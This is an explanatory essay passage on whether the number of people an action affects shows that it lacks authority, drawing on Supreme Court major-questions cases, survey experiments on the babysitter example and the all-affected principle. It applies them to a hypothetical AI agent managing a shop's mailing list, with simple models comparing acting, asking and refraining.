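A head count also leaves out whether people gain or lose. The US Department of Labor announced that the rule would increase protections for 84 million workers, the same number the Court soon treated as a sign of overreach. Prelogar cited OSHA's forecast that the rule would save over 6,500 lives and prevent over 250,000 hospitalizations in six months. If that forecast was right, the rule would have saved the life of about one covered worker in 13,000. Counting the people affected can't settle how to weigh large benefits to relatively few people against small burdens on millions.

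The EU AI Act treats the intensity of a harm and the number of people it affects as separate considerations. The Act places stricter duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as certain uses in employment. Under *Article 7*, the European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within an area already listed and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. Among other criteria, the Commission must consider the potential extent of the harm, including its intensity, its ability to affect many people, and whether it would fall disproportionately on a particular group. A system that did grave harm to a small minority could therefore score high on intensity and low on number.

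The criteria also separate use from harm. According to *Article 7*, a summary by the compliance company Securiti, the Commission must consider both how widely people use a system, or are likely to, and how far any harm could extend. A translation tool with a hundred million users may harm very few of them. Article 7 sets no minimum number of people and no formula for weighing the intensity of harm against the number of people affected, so the Commission will have to use judgment, much as American judges do. There is no practice to learn from yet. After a postponement in 2026, the EU AI Act applies this article to the listed uses from December 2, 2027.

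### The reach a claimed power would permit

All the numbers so far count people affected by a particular order. Judges in major questions cases also consider what else an agency could do if its reading of the statute were correct, which can reach many more people. OSHA's rule left out employers with fewer than 100 workers because, as Prelogar explained, OSHA was proceeding in steps and collecting information on whether smaller employers could comply. On OSHA's reading of the statute, a later rule could have extended the requirements to many of the remaining third of private-sector workers.

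Potential reach is harder to measure than actual reach because it depends on how one describes the power. In the eviction case, the Court read the CDC as claiming authority to take any measure it thought necessary against disease, and asked whether this would include free computers for people working from home. Fletcher described the power more narrowly, treating the moratorium as a way to limit the movement of people who might be infectious, as a quarantine does, and argued that the Court could uphold it without deciding whether the statute allowed anything else. Under that description, the power would not extend to free computers.

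Fletcher's narrower description fits the order, but he offered it as the least that the statute allowed and did not say what the statute's outer limit was. He did point to some constraints, such as the requirement that a measure be necessary and the power of courts to strike down arbitrary decisions. These did not persuade the Court, because the CDC would be the first to judge whether a measure was necessary. The disagreement shows why a claim about potential reach should state the reading of the authority it relies on. Without one, a critic can make almost any power look limitless by describing it in general enough terms. An agency can also describe only the latest use of a power, which makes it look modest.

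### Economic or political significance

The major questions doctrine refers to "economic and political significance," and it is unclear which of the two the number of people affected measures. Lam suggests that it may have more to do with political significance, because a rule that affects many people does so directly, whereas a rule aimed at companies or industries affects individuals only when the companies pass the effects on. But she adds that a rule that touches many people's livelihoods, housing, finances or prices also matters to the economy. She also lists the number of people affected among the economic facts, and of the four factors in Kavanaugh's 2017 dissent, she treats only congressional and public attention as political.

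The suggestion is partly right. Each adult citizen generally has one vote, however rich or poor, so a head count weights everyone equally, as an election does and a sum of money does not. But directness is a poor dividing line. The OSHA rule bound companies, which would have passed its effects on to their workers, yet the Court relied on the number of people more in that case than in any other. A count can also miss political significance entirely, as it would have in the Oregon assisted suicide case.

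The classification would matter most if a court required an action to be both politically and economically significant, a question that Lam raises and leaves open. An order affecting 50 million people at trivial cost might then meet the political requirement but not the economic one. The Court has not separated the two kinds of significance in its reasoning. It has usually cited people, money and public controversy together, so it is safer to treat the number of people as a fact that may bear on either kind.

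### Reach as the word is used from here on

The indirect count is the least useful of the four for telling a major action from an ordinary one, because nearly every federal action affects everyone if indirect effects count in full. Lam observes that the insurance credits in *King* affected all Americans through the tax system, and that the power plant rule in *West Virginia* could have raised electricity prices for every household. Both statements are reasonable, but a minor change to a tax credit also affects every taxpayer slightly.

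From here on, reach therefore means the number of people whose situation an action directly changes, compared with what would have happened without it. A change is direct if it comes from the action itself or from someone doing what the action requires. Both helpful and harmful changes count. By this definition, the OSHA rule covered 84.2 million workers but had a reach of about 25 million. Large indirect effects, such as the infections that the CDC hoped to prevent, need separate mention. So do depth, share and potential reach, because none of them can be worked out from reach alone.

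The same definition applies to the shop owner's mailing list. If an AI agent checks all 40,000 addresses and merges 900 duplicates, its coverage is 40,000 and its reach is at most 900 people, who will now get one copy of each message instead of two. If it checks the same addresses and removes 6,000 subscribers who have not opened a message in six months, its coverage is still 40,000, but its reach is about 6,000 people, who will stop hearing from the shop.

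## Why breadth might show that authority is missing

An AI agent that removes 6,000 subscribers from a mailing list affects more people than one that merges 900 duplicates, but that difference alone doesn't show that the owner allowed the merging and not the removals. We also need a reason to think that the number of people affected bears on what the owner permitted. Judges and scholars have offered two such reasons, one based on how people give instructions and one based on consent. A third, based on the harm that mistakes cause, is mostly implicit in their writing, and a small model makes it easier to examine.

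### Silence as evidence

Justice Barrett's argument is about meaning. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who want to permit something unusually large generally say so.
2. The action would be unusually large for an instruction of this kind.
3. The instruction does not mention it.
4. So the person who gave the instruction probably did not mean to permit it.

The conclusion is only probable, and other clues can outweigh it. Barrett made this point with the babysitter who takes the children to an amusement park overnight. *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (Tobia, Walters and Slocum, 2024) reproduces the passage in full from her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska*. She thought permission to spend money on fun normally covers the local ice cream parlor or movie theater. But even without express permission for the trip, she would have judged it differently if the parent had left tickets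 to the park on the counter, pointed out the suitcases or mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend. It would also matter if the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before, or was their grandparent.

Silence in an instruction can be informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agent initially thinks it equally likely that the shop owner does and does not want an email to go to all 40,000 subscribers, that an owner who wanted one would mention it four times out of five, and that an owner who did not would say nothing about it. If the instruction doesn't mention an email, the chance that the owner wants one falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. An owner who wanted duplicates merged might mention it only one time in ten, so the same silence would lower that chance only from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

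The argument therefore depends on its first premise, and the babysitter example only partly supports that premise. The amusement park costs more than the movie theater, is farther away and involves a night in a hotel, but it affects the same few children. The example supports a point about breadth only if people feel as much need to mention that an action will reach many people as they do to mention a large expense. That is plausible for an unplanned email to 40,000 people, but much less so for the monthly newsletter, which an owner would tell an employee to send without mentioning the number of recipients.

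Justice Gorsuch doubts that common sense explains even the babysitter example. In *Learning Resources*, the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff case, he pointed out that children do have fun on rollercoasters, so the trip fits the ordinary meaning of the parent's words. He thinks the trip seems wrong only because the babysitter is using the parents' power, and a long-standing norm requires clear permission for extraordinary uses of someone else's power. He tested this by changing who receives the instruction. If one parent leaves the children with the other, the same trip may well be fine. On a kibbutz, where the community raises children together, he thought the answer "hardly obvious."

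These variations don't separate the two views as well as Gorsuch suggests. Barrett had already said that a grandparent might have more freedom than a hired babysitter, and she can treat the relationship as part of the context. Gorsuch's factual objection is harder to answer. He observed in a footnote that she had offered no evidence of what people expect when they read different grants of power.

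Barrett replied that she had never claimed that common sense alone explains the Court's decisions. She argued that a reasonable reader of a statute also knows that the Constitution gives all legislative power to Congress, and so expects Congress to make "the big-time policy calls itself." This constitutional argument doesn't apply to private instructions, such as a shop owner's instructions about a mailing list, because no constitution reserves the major decisions to the owner. Her claim about ordinary communication still applies, and it is also the part of her argument that researchers can test.

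The history Gorsuch cites gives little support to counting the people affected. He quotes Lord Camden, the judge in *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), who said that a power claimed by the executive should be "as clear as it is extensive." This suggests that a broader power requires clearer words, but the case concerned the seizure of a single author's papers under a warrant in an investigation of seditious libel. In an 1857 case from Cahaba, Alabama, the town's charter expressly let it license liquor sellers, and the town set the price of a license at $1,000. The court held that this amounted to banning the sale of liquor, which the charter did not expressly allow. In both cases the judges objected to the kind of power, regardless of how many people it had affected so far. Its potential reach may still have mattered, since a government that can seize one author's papers on such a warrant can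 seize anyone's.

Law professor Anita Krishnakumar raises a different problem for Barrett in *What the New Major Questions Doctrine Is Not* (2024). She argues that ordinary readers would not know the facts that trigger the doctrine, such as a rule's economic impact or the agency's past practice. The number of people affected is often just as hard for a reader to know. Nobody who read the disease-control statute in 1944 could have worked out how many tenants an eviction ban would protect in 2021. The objection applies less to a shop owner, who probably knows roughly how long the mailing list is, and to an AI agent that can count the addresses before it acts.

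### What ordinary readers say

Tobia and his co-authors set out to supply the missing evidence. As they first reconstruct her argument, Barrett needs ordinary people to understand a general grant of power as covering only the most reasonable ways of carrying it out, unless something else in the context supports a bolder one. They note that the obvious point that context affects meaning is not enough.

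The researchers recruited about 500 US residents online and analyzed the answers of the 475 who passed attention checks. Every participant read about a parent who hires a babysitter for two days and a night, hands over a credit card, and says to use it to "make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each participant was randomly assigned one of five endings. Participants said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the response was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated these questions in a later experiment and analyzed the answers of 445 people. The table gives the results for four of the endings.

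| What the babysitter did | Saw a violation, first experiment | Saw a violation, repeat | Average reasonableness, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a movie | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with the children and spent nothing | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |

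In the fifth ending, the babysitter used the card only to rent a movie and watched it alone. More than 80 percent of participants in each experiment called that a violation, so they were not approving every ending. But only 8 percent objected to the trip that Barrett expected common sense to rule out.

Defenders of the doctrine questioned whether the researchers had asked the right people. Josh Blackman, a law professor writing for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, thought a road trip with a hotel stay would need express authorization, and wondered whether he was an outlier. He and Ilan Wurman, another law professor, suggested that parents' views were the relevant ones. In the repeat study, 38 percent of participants had children, and 7 percent of those parents saw a violation, as did 10 percent of people who had hired a babysitter.

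Wurman also objected to the question because a babysitter might exceed the permission without literally violating the instruction. He predicted that asking about authorization would almost certainly produce a different answer. Tobia and colleagues added such a question to the repeat study, and 85 percent said that the instruction authorized the trip. When asked whether an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it, only 57 percent said yes. Tobia and colleagues discount this result because participants may not imagine an ordinary person as someone who sticks closely to the text. But Barrett's argument is about ordinary readers, so this question is close to her claim. The answers still go against her, though by a much smaller margin than the 8 percent figure suggests.

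Another reason for caution is that nine in ten participants thought bringing a live alligator into the house followed the instruction, which suggests they were probably judging whether the act fit the words. Their judgments about violations support this reading, since they correlated more strongly with the instruction's literal meaning (0.67) than with its purpose (0.49). The reasonableness ratings were more closely related to purpose, and on these the trip scored about two points below the pizza. A babysitter who wants to know what the parent would welcome, and not just what the parent could fairly call disobedience, would learn more from the reasonableness ratings.

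The story may also have encouraged approval, because the parent tells the babysitter to use the card and every version ends with a report that the children had fun. Another contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, who defends the doctrine, conceded that the results were unfavorable to it but called the test "far from a conclusive one." That seems right, since the experiments undermine Barrett's confidence about this example but don't show how people would read an instruction when acting on a broad reading had turned out badly.

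The endings also do not test breadth, because none of them changes how many people the babysitter's decision affects. A direct test would keep the activity the same and vary the number of people, perhaps by having the babysitter buy pizza for the two children, for ten of their friends or for every family on the street.

An agent can fail to follow an instruction by doing too little, so choosing the narrowest reading is not always safe. In the first experiment, participants were about six times as likely to see a violation when the babysitter spent nothing as when the babysitter took the children away overnight.

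Wurman's version of the argument from meaning concerns high stakes rather than the unusually large actions in Barrett's version. He argues that people read instructions more cautiously when a lot depends on them, so the same words become less clear. He uses an example from philosophy in which Bob wants to put off a Friday trip to the bank until Saturday. Bob says he knows the bank will be open tomorrow, because he remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. Many philosophers have thought that Bob's claim to know this is true if little depends on the deposit, but false if an important check will bounce unless the money arrives in time.

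When Tobia's team gave the two versions to 469 people, 95 percent agreed that Bob knew in the low-stakes version and 86 percent in the high-stakes one. The team then showed each participant one of four statements of the bank's hours, ranging from "The bank is open on Saturdays" to a vague reference to regular business hours. The stakes had no detectable effect on whether people found the statement clear. Wurman's side objected that the rule should be unclear to Bob, who has something to lose, but a follow-up question about what was clear to Bob also showed no effect. These results suggest that raising the stakes does little to change what people think words mean. If breadth matters because it raises the stakes, it may affect something other than how people interpret the words.

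### The consent of the people affected

Gorsuch's concurrence in the OSHA vaccination case, which Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas joined, relied on consent. *Major questions about the Major Questions Doctrine*, an article from the libertarian legal group Pacific Legal Foundation, quotes him as saying that the doctrine keeps lawmaking "with the people's elected representatives." He applied this to agencies that seek to regulate "the daily lives and liberties of millions of Americans." The conservative website Townhall printed the full sentence, in which Gorsuch wrote that such an agency must at least be able to trace its power to "a clear grant of authority from Congress."

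The argument assumes that people should live only under laws they have consented to, and that they consent by electing a legislature. Voters do not elect the officials who run agencies. A rule that governs the daily lives of millions is in effect a law, so an agency that makes such a rule needs to show that the legislature agreed to it, and vague wording in a statute does not show this.

Krishnakumar finds a gap between the first step and the last. Gorsuch's remarks about consent come from his defense of the nondelegation doctrine, which says that Congress may not hand over its legislative power even if it wants to. Gorsuch then describes the major questions doctrine as guarding against delegations that Congress did not intend, which Krishnakumar points out is a different problem. Clear wording cannot make a delegation valid if Congress may not give the power away. If Congress may give it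 away and did so in broad terms, the people's representatives have already consented. Clear wording helps only when there is real doubt about what Congress meant, and a judge has to resolve that doubt by returning to the evidence of meaning.

Barrett makes a similar objection. If the Constitution allows Congress to give the executive a power, she asks of judges, "who are we to get in the way?" Gorsuch answers that officials have strong incentives to exploit any doubt in their own favor. The law review article *NFIB v. OSHA* likewise presents his theory as a way to police agencies that stretch statutes beyond what the text can justify. Such incentives are a reason to distrust an agency's reading of its own powers. But they can be just as strong when a rule affects a few hundred people, so they don't explain why Gorsuch wrote of millions.

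A more general principle in political theory is that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). On this principle, a warehouse worker has a claim to a say in the OSHA rule because it changes her own life. Her claim is equally strong whether the rule covers 84 million other workers or none. Affecting more people creates more claims, but the principle sets no minimum number. It therefore supports a rule based on whether anyone is affected rather than on how many people are. Gorsuch's phrase "daily lives and liberties" fits the principle better than his "millions" does.

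The principle becomes very broad when applied strictly. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, noticed that who a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part in deciding. To avoid this circularity, he concluded that the principle must include everyone any possible outcome might affect, which is nearly everyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading but argues that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of settling who belongs in a decision-making group. It would be equally useless as a sign of missing authority, because almost any action would trigger it.

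A narrower version of the principle counts only significant effects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes the underlying intuition as a wish to have a say in decisions that "significantly affect my life." Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, consider going further and weighting each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects her compared with others. Suppose a decision matters 50 times as much to each of 10 people as to each of 400 others. The 10 would then have 500 units of voting weight in total, and the other 400 people would have 400. The number of people affected still matters under this scheme, but a few people with a great deal at stake can outweigh many with little.

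The number of people affected changes how anyone could obtain their consent, but not whether they deserve a say. An AI agent can write to one subscriber and ask whether she minds, but 40,000 subscribers can't easily discuss a proposal and agree on it. If they voted, each would have little influence. Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that extending the vote dilutes the power of those who already have it. Large groups usually have to act through representatives. This may be the best defense of Gorsuch's reference to millions, since a legislature is about the only body that can consent for that many people.

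The argument also changes when the principal is a private party rather than Congress. Most adults affected by a federal rule can vote for the Congress that authorized it, so a statute can provide both the principal's permission and, indirectly, the public's consent. A shop's subscribers do not elect its owner. If the owner clearly tells an AI agent to remove 6,000 of them, the agent has the owner's authority even though no subscriber has agreed. The agent would still need the owner's permission if all 6,000 were happy to go. The subscribers' lack of consent may be a reason to treat them carefully, but it is poor evidence that the owner withheld permission.

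### The cost of a mistake

An agent can think that an action is probably authorized and still have good reason not to take it yet. Tobia and his co-authors suggest that, in the bank example, higher stakes may leave Bob's knowledge unchanged but alter whether he should join the line on Friday. They cite a study by Su Wu in which stakes affected Chinese participants' judgments about action but not about knowledge.

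They also describe an experiment by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou in which people imagined that they had proofread a joint paper and said they knew it contained no typos. In the neutral version, 94 percent stood by the claim. The share fell to 76 percent after participants learned that the co-author's scholarship depended on the paper, and to 42 percent after they learned that their own past proofreading had been poor. High stakes made people less willing to stand by a claim, but bad evidence had a much larger effect.

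In the same way, an action's wide reach might not change the probability that it is authorized, but might raise the probability an agent needs before acting. None of the justices sets out this argument in full. Gorsuch comes closest when he warns that Congress may be unable to take back a power once a court has read it into a statute, which makes it especially harmful for a court to do so by mistake. The following model illustrates the argument with invented numbers.

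Let p be the probability that the action is authorized, and G the gain from taking it if it is. If it is not authorized, each of the N people it affects suffers a loss of h. Refraining counts as zero. The expected value of acting is then pG − (1 − p)Nh, and acting beats refraining only if

p > Nh / (G + Nh).

Suppose an action yields a total gain of 100 if it is authorized and a loss of 1 per person affected if it is not. The action is worth taking if the probability of authorization is above 0.09 when it affects 10 people, or above 0.91 when it affects 1,000. An agent that is 60 percent sure it is authorized should therefore act in the first case and refrain in the second, even though it has the same evidence about what its principal wants.

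That result depends on the gain staying the same as the number of people grows. An agent that deletes thousands of customer records to free up storage for its user fits this description, because the user gains the same space however many customers lose something they need. But many broad actions also have broad benefits. If the gain is g for each person, then G = Ng and the condition becomes

p > h / (g + h).

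The number of people cancels out. If the gain and loss per person are both 1, the agent needs to be more than 50 percent sure that it has authority, whether it affects ten people or ten million. This is the main objection to arguing for restraint from the harm of mistakes in cases like the OSHA mandate. Each additional worker adds to the harm if the rule is unlawful, but also to the lives it may save if it is lawful. Breadth raises the required probability only to the extent that possible losses grow faster than possible gains.

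The model also assumes that everyone suffers the same loss, that losses add up and that unauthorized actions do harm. But an unauthorized action can help people, as the eviction ban presumably helped many tenants. G has to include the harm the action would prevent, which may be large in an emergency and so lower the probability the agent needs. h is higher when a loss can't be undone, so it should be higher for a mistaken email to the whole list than for a mistaken draft.

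So far the agent can only act or refrain. Suppose it can also ask its principal, at a cost of c, and get a correct answer. It then acts only if the action is authorized, so the expected value of asking is pG − c. Asking beats acting whenever

(1 − p)Nh > c.

The gain drops out of this comparison, so it no longer matters whether the gain grows with the number of people. The more people an unauthorized action would harm, the more valuable it is to ask. Asking is also better than refraining as long as pG is greater than c. Affecting more people never makes that condition harder to meet, and makes it easier if the gain grows with the number of people.

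The table shows the expected values for an agent that is 95 percent sure, with the same gain of 100, a loss of 1 per person and a loss of 2 for asking.

| People affected | Act | Ask | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5 | 93 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 93 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 93 | 0 |
| 40,000 | −1,905 | 93 | 0 |

Asking becomes better than acting once the action affects more than 40 people, while refraining becomes better than acting only above 1,900. Refraining is never better than asking in the table. Breadth therefore supports asking more firmly than it supports refraining. If the agent can easily ask, a large number of affected people is a reason to check an uncertain permission rather than abandon the task.

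The burden of asking, c, may also depend on the number of people. While an agency waits for a new statute, everyone its rule would have protected may remain exposed. If the delay harms each person by k, then c = Nk, and asking is better than acting only when (1 − p)h is greater than k. The number of people cancels out again. Asking the shop's owner is different because it interrupts one person for a minute, whether the list has 40 addresses or 40,000. But if the owner approves every request without reading it, asking still interrupts the owner and prevents no mistakes.

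## Where the number of people misleads

The number of people affected can make an authorized action look suspect or fail to reveal an unauthorized one. The Supreme Court allowed a vaccination rule covering about 10 million health-care workers on the same day that it blocked OSHA's vaccination rule. Sixteen years earlier, it had ruled against an attorney general in a dispute over a law that about 40 patients a year were using.

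### A broad rule that the Court allowed

The secretary of health and human services runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public programs that pay for the care of many older, disabled and poorer Americans. In November 2021, the secretary required health-care facilities to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19 to keep receiving money from these programs, with exemptions for medical and religious reasons. The rule applied to more than 10 million workers according to SCOTUSblog, and more than 17 million according to AJMC, the website of a journal on managed care.

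In *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court voted five to four to let the rule take effect. The statute allows the secretary to set requirements "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients, and the Court thought that the rule "fits neatly within the language of the statute," according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The secretary had found that at some facilities 35 percent or more of the staff were unvaccinated, that the virus passed easily from staff to patients, and that fear of catching it could keep patients from seeking care. The rule therefore served the statute's stated purpose of protecting patients.

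The Court also considered what earlier secretaries had done. Facilities in the two programs had always had to meet conditions on safe care as well as accounting, and those conditions routinely covered health workers' qualifications and duties. The Court admitted that the vaccination rule went further than earlier infection-control measures, but noted that no secretary had faced an infection problem of this size. It added that vaccination requirements are common in American health care.

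Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the secretary had "effectively mandated vaccination for 10 million healthcare workers." He thought the government had based its claim of authority on a "hodgepodge" of provisions, and that the phrase about health and safety covered only administrative requirements like those listed before it. He argued that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to allow a nationwide mandate. The Court had accepted much the same argument against OSHA that day.

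The votes give little support to the idea that the results differed because 10 million is a much smaller number than 84 million. Thomas and Justices Samuel Alito, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett opposed both rules, while Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan would have allowed both. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh treated the two rules differently, and neither explained why in an opinion. Kavanaugh had listed the number of people affected as a factor in 2017, so the smaller number may have made the rule easier for him to accept. But less than five months earlier, he and Roberts had been in the majority that treated the 6 to 17 million tenants affected as a reason to rule against the CDC.

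The burden on each worker doesn't explain the results either. The health-care rule survived even though, unlike OSHA's rule, it had no testing alternative. It was therefore harder on workers who did not want the vaccine and did not qualify for an exemption.

The fit between the rule and the secretary's usual work is a better explanation. Even an ordinary condition on these facilities, such as a new handwashing procedure, could change what millions of workers do. An instruction's expected reach is the number of people it would affect if carried out in the ordinary way. When expected reach is already in the millions, a count of 10 million is weak evidence that the secretary has exceeded the statute. But OSHA's ordinary rules also affect millions of people, so expected reach alone can't distinguish the two cases. The Court also saw a difference in kind, because the secretary had long regulated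 how health workers protect patients, while OSHA had never adopted a general public health measure.

The National Law Review's *Key Takeaways for the Regulated Community* gives a simpler explanation, that the government was using its spending to influence behavior. A facility could in theory refuse the money and ignore the condition, but a hospital that depends on Medicare patients has little real choice, and a nurse who works there has no say in whether it takes part. In the later student loan case, the Court also refused to exempt benefits from the major questions doctrine. The link to spending probably mattered mostly because the statute was about conditions of this type, which is again a matter of fit.

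### Forty patients a year

Oregon voters legalized physician-assisted suicide for terminally ill adults in 1994 and voted to keep the law in 1997. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Eighth Annual Report on Oregon's Death with Dignity Act* (2006) lists 246 deaths under the law over eight years, with 16 in 1998, a peak of 42 in 2003 and 38 in 2005. In 2005, about one in 800 deaths in the state occurred under the law.

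In 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that assisting suicide was not a legitimate medical purpose for prescribing federally controlled drugs. Doctors who kept prescribing them for that purpose could lose the federal registration they needed to prescribe such drugs, and could be prosecuted. Because every prescription under the Oregon law was for a controlled drug, the declaration threatened to end assisted suicide there.

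In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the attorney general. Congress had required him to consider five listed factors before revoking even one doctor's registration on public interest grounds. He also had to follow a formal procedure and accept the health secretary's findings on medical questions before adding a drug to the controlled list. The majority found it implausible that Congress had set these limits so carefully and then, "just by implication," let him turn a whole class of medical practice into a crime. An earlier attorney general, Janet Reno, had concluded that the statute gave her no such power, and bills to grant it had failed in Congress.

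The official summary of the decision adds that the importance of assisted suicide made such an indirect grant of power "all the more suspect." The issue was important because of a national moral debate, though it directly affected very few people. The Court relied mainly on the structure of the statute, but it also treated that importance as a reason to doubt that Congress had delegated the question.

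The count of 40 leaves out the many more people who cared about having the option but didn't use it. In a study cited in the Oregon report, 17 percent of dying Oregonians had considered assisted suicide seriously enough to discuss it with their families, which would be about 5,000 of the roughly 31,000 people who die in the state each year. That is still far fewer than the 10 million workers in *Missouri*. Use of the law has also grown about tenfold, from 64 prescriptions in 2005 to 637 recipients in 2025, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *2025 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary* (2026), but it would be strange to conclude that the legal question is now ten times as important.

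A better reply is to consider how many people the claimed power could affect. On Ashcroft's reading, an attorney general could have decided what counted as legitimate medicine for every doctor who prescribes controlled drugs. This is a good reason to worry about the reading, but relying on it means giving up the idea that the number of people an action affects reveals the problem. Someone has to work out what else the claimed power would allow before they can see the danger.

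### When the problem itself is broad

Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan dissented jointly in the OSHA case. The statute lets OSHA issue emergency rules to protect employees from "grave danger" caused by "new hazards," and they thought a rule against a deadly new virus at work fit those words. In their view, the majority had invented a requirement that the danger be specific to the workplace. They pointed out that OSHA has long applied rules on fire, faulty electrical installations and emergency exits to nearly all workplaces, even though the same dangers exist in hotels, schools and homes.

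Those examples also count against relying on the number of people. The fire and electrical rules cover more workers than the vaccination rule, which exempted smaller employers, but hardly anyone would call a required fire exit an extraordinary use of power. The dissenters answered the charge that the vaccination rule was too broad. If it was far-reaching, they wrote, "it no more than reflects the scope of the crisis," as quoted by OnLabor (2022), a labor law blog. The rule had to apply in offices, factories and shops because the virus spread in all of them.

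The majority in *Missouri* accepted a similar argument on the same day, when it excused the novelty of the health-care rule by pointing to the size of the infection problem.

But a law about a large problem doesn't necessarily grant every large power over it. The scale of the pandemic could also explain the breadth of a national curfew or an order closing every restaurant, but nobody thought OSHA could impose either. The scale explains why an effective response would affect many people, but it doesn't show which responses Congress authorized or which agency it put in charge of them.

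The majority distinguished vaccination from OSHA's usual rules by its effect on each worker. A vaccination, it noted, "cannot be undone at the end of the workday," whereas a fire exit affects workers only while they are at work. The distinction is less persuasive for workers whose employers let them wear masks and take tests instead. Either way, it would apply equally to a rule covering 84 workers or 84 million.

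Suppose a data breach exposes the passwords to all 40,000 of the shop's customer accounts, and the owner tells an AI agent to secure the accounts. The agent could make every customer choose a new password, or it could delete every account. Both actions affect 40,000 people because the breach exposed that many accounts, but the owner would expect only the password reset.

The dissenters also objected to the harm the Court's order would do, citing OSHA's forecast that its rule would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent 250,000 hospitalizations. The challengers predicted that the rule would lead to billions of dollars in compliance costs and hundreds of thousands of resignations. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the majority declined to weigh these effects against each other, saying that this was "not our role."

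The majority could fairly set the 6,500 lives aside if breadth matters as evidence of what Congress meant, because a forecast of lives saved shows that a rule would be useful, not that Congress allowed it. But if breadth matters because large-scale mistakes do more harm, the lives saved must also count, as part of the possible gain.

### Many small effects and one grave one

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example of how adding up effects on different people can go wrong. He imagines that Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue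 him immediately, whether one million or a hundred million people are watching.

Simple addition gives a different answer. Let H be the harm to Jones of waiting and s the loss to each viewer from the interruption. If N people are watching, the total loss from rescuing him now is Ns, and addition favors leaving him there whenever

N > H / s.

If Jones's pain, H, is a million times as large as each viewer's loss, s, the combined loss of two million viewers outweighs it. Making s smaller only raises the number of viewers required, as long as missing part of the match counts for something.

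Scanlon avoids this result by comparing the objections individuals could make. Jones can object to an hour of agony, and a viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of soccer. Another million viewers would add more weak objections but would not make any of them stronger.

This method has its own difficulties. If rescuers can save either one person or five others from the same injury, most people think they should save the five. Scanlon agrees, and he lets numbers break ties between equally strong individual objections. Governments also accept a few grave harms in exchange for many small benefits. A higher speed limit saves millions of drivers a few minutes each, and some people die as a result. One response is that every driver accepts a small risk, whereas Jones is already in pain. But the answer then depends on when we make the comparison.

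The OSHA rule has the same complication, because comparing individuals one at a time could count against the rule beforehand and in its favor afterward. Beforehand, the average covered worker had about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being saved by the rule, and some would have had to accept an unwanted injection in exchange. Afterward, if the forecast was right, about 6,500 people would be alive because of the rule, and few of those it burdened would have lost anything comparable.

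Scanlon asks what the rescuers should do, but his case can be adapted to ask what someone has authorized. Suppose the station's owner has told an engineer to keep the match on the air and has said nothing about accidents. Turning off the transmitter would affect millions of people, and leaving Jones where he is would affect one. If only the number of people affected mattered, the engineer would need clear permission to interrupt the match but not to let Jones suffer. Almost any owner would want the opposite. An AI agent running the transmitter would make the same mistake if it treated only the number of viewers as a reason for caution.

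Small effects can become serious when many fall on the same person. One unnecessary email is a minor nuisance to each of 40,000 subscribers, but if 200 shops send one on the same day, someone on all their lists may miss a message that matters. That person can make a strong objection even if no one else's annoyance is counted. Counting each shop's subscribers would not reveal how seriously that person was affected.

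### What the number predicts

Lower-court judges do use the number of people affected, but they disagree about how large it has to be. In *Elephants in Mouseholes*, Ritter (2024) used a keyword search to find lower-court cases about the major questions doctrine from June 30, 2022, through June 29, 2023. Judges ruled on the merits of a major questions argument in 25 of them, and the government won ten. They found a major question in six of the 25, and the government won one of those six. Judges relied most on political significance, novelty and the number of people affected, and gave less weight to economic cost than the challengers did. In *Kovac v. Wray*, a Texas court found that a terrorist watchlist affecting a million Americans raised a major question, partly because it intruded so far on their liberty. In *Arizona v. Walsh*, another court decided that a minimum wage rule affecting 1.8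 million employees affected too few people to be major, because the Supreme Court had not applied the doctrine to the health-care vaccination rule, which affected more than 10 million. That reasoning is doubtful if the health-care rule survived because it fit the statute. Ritter's sample is also small, and it ends the day before the Supreme Court decided the student loan case.

The table lists these two cases and six from the Supreme Court, roughly in order of the number of people. The numbers come from judges or officials, so some measure coverage and others measure reach.

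| Case | People | Effect on each person | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | 84 million workers | Vaccination, or testing and a mask | Lost |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | 43 million borrowers | Cancellation of some or all student debt | Lost |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | 6 to 17 million tenants | Temporary protection from eviction | Lost |
| *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) | Over 10 million health workers | Vaccination, with no testing option | Won |
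| *King v. Burwell* (2015) | "Millions" of insurance customers | Help with the cost of insurance | Won |
| *Arizona v. Walsh* (2023) | 1.8 million employees | A higher minimum wage | Won |
| *Kovac v. Wray* (2023) | 1 million people | Airport searches and questioning | Won |
| *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) | About 40 patients a year | Loss of a legal way to end their lives | Lost |

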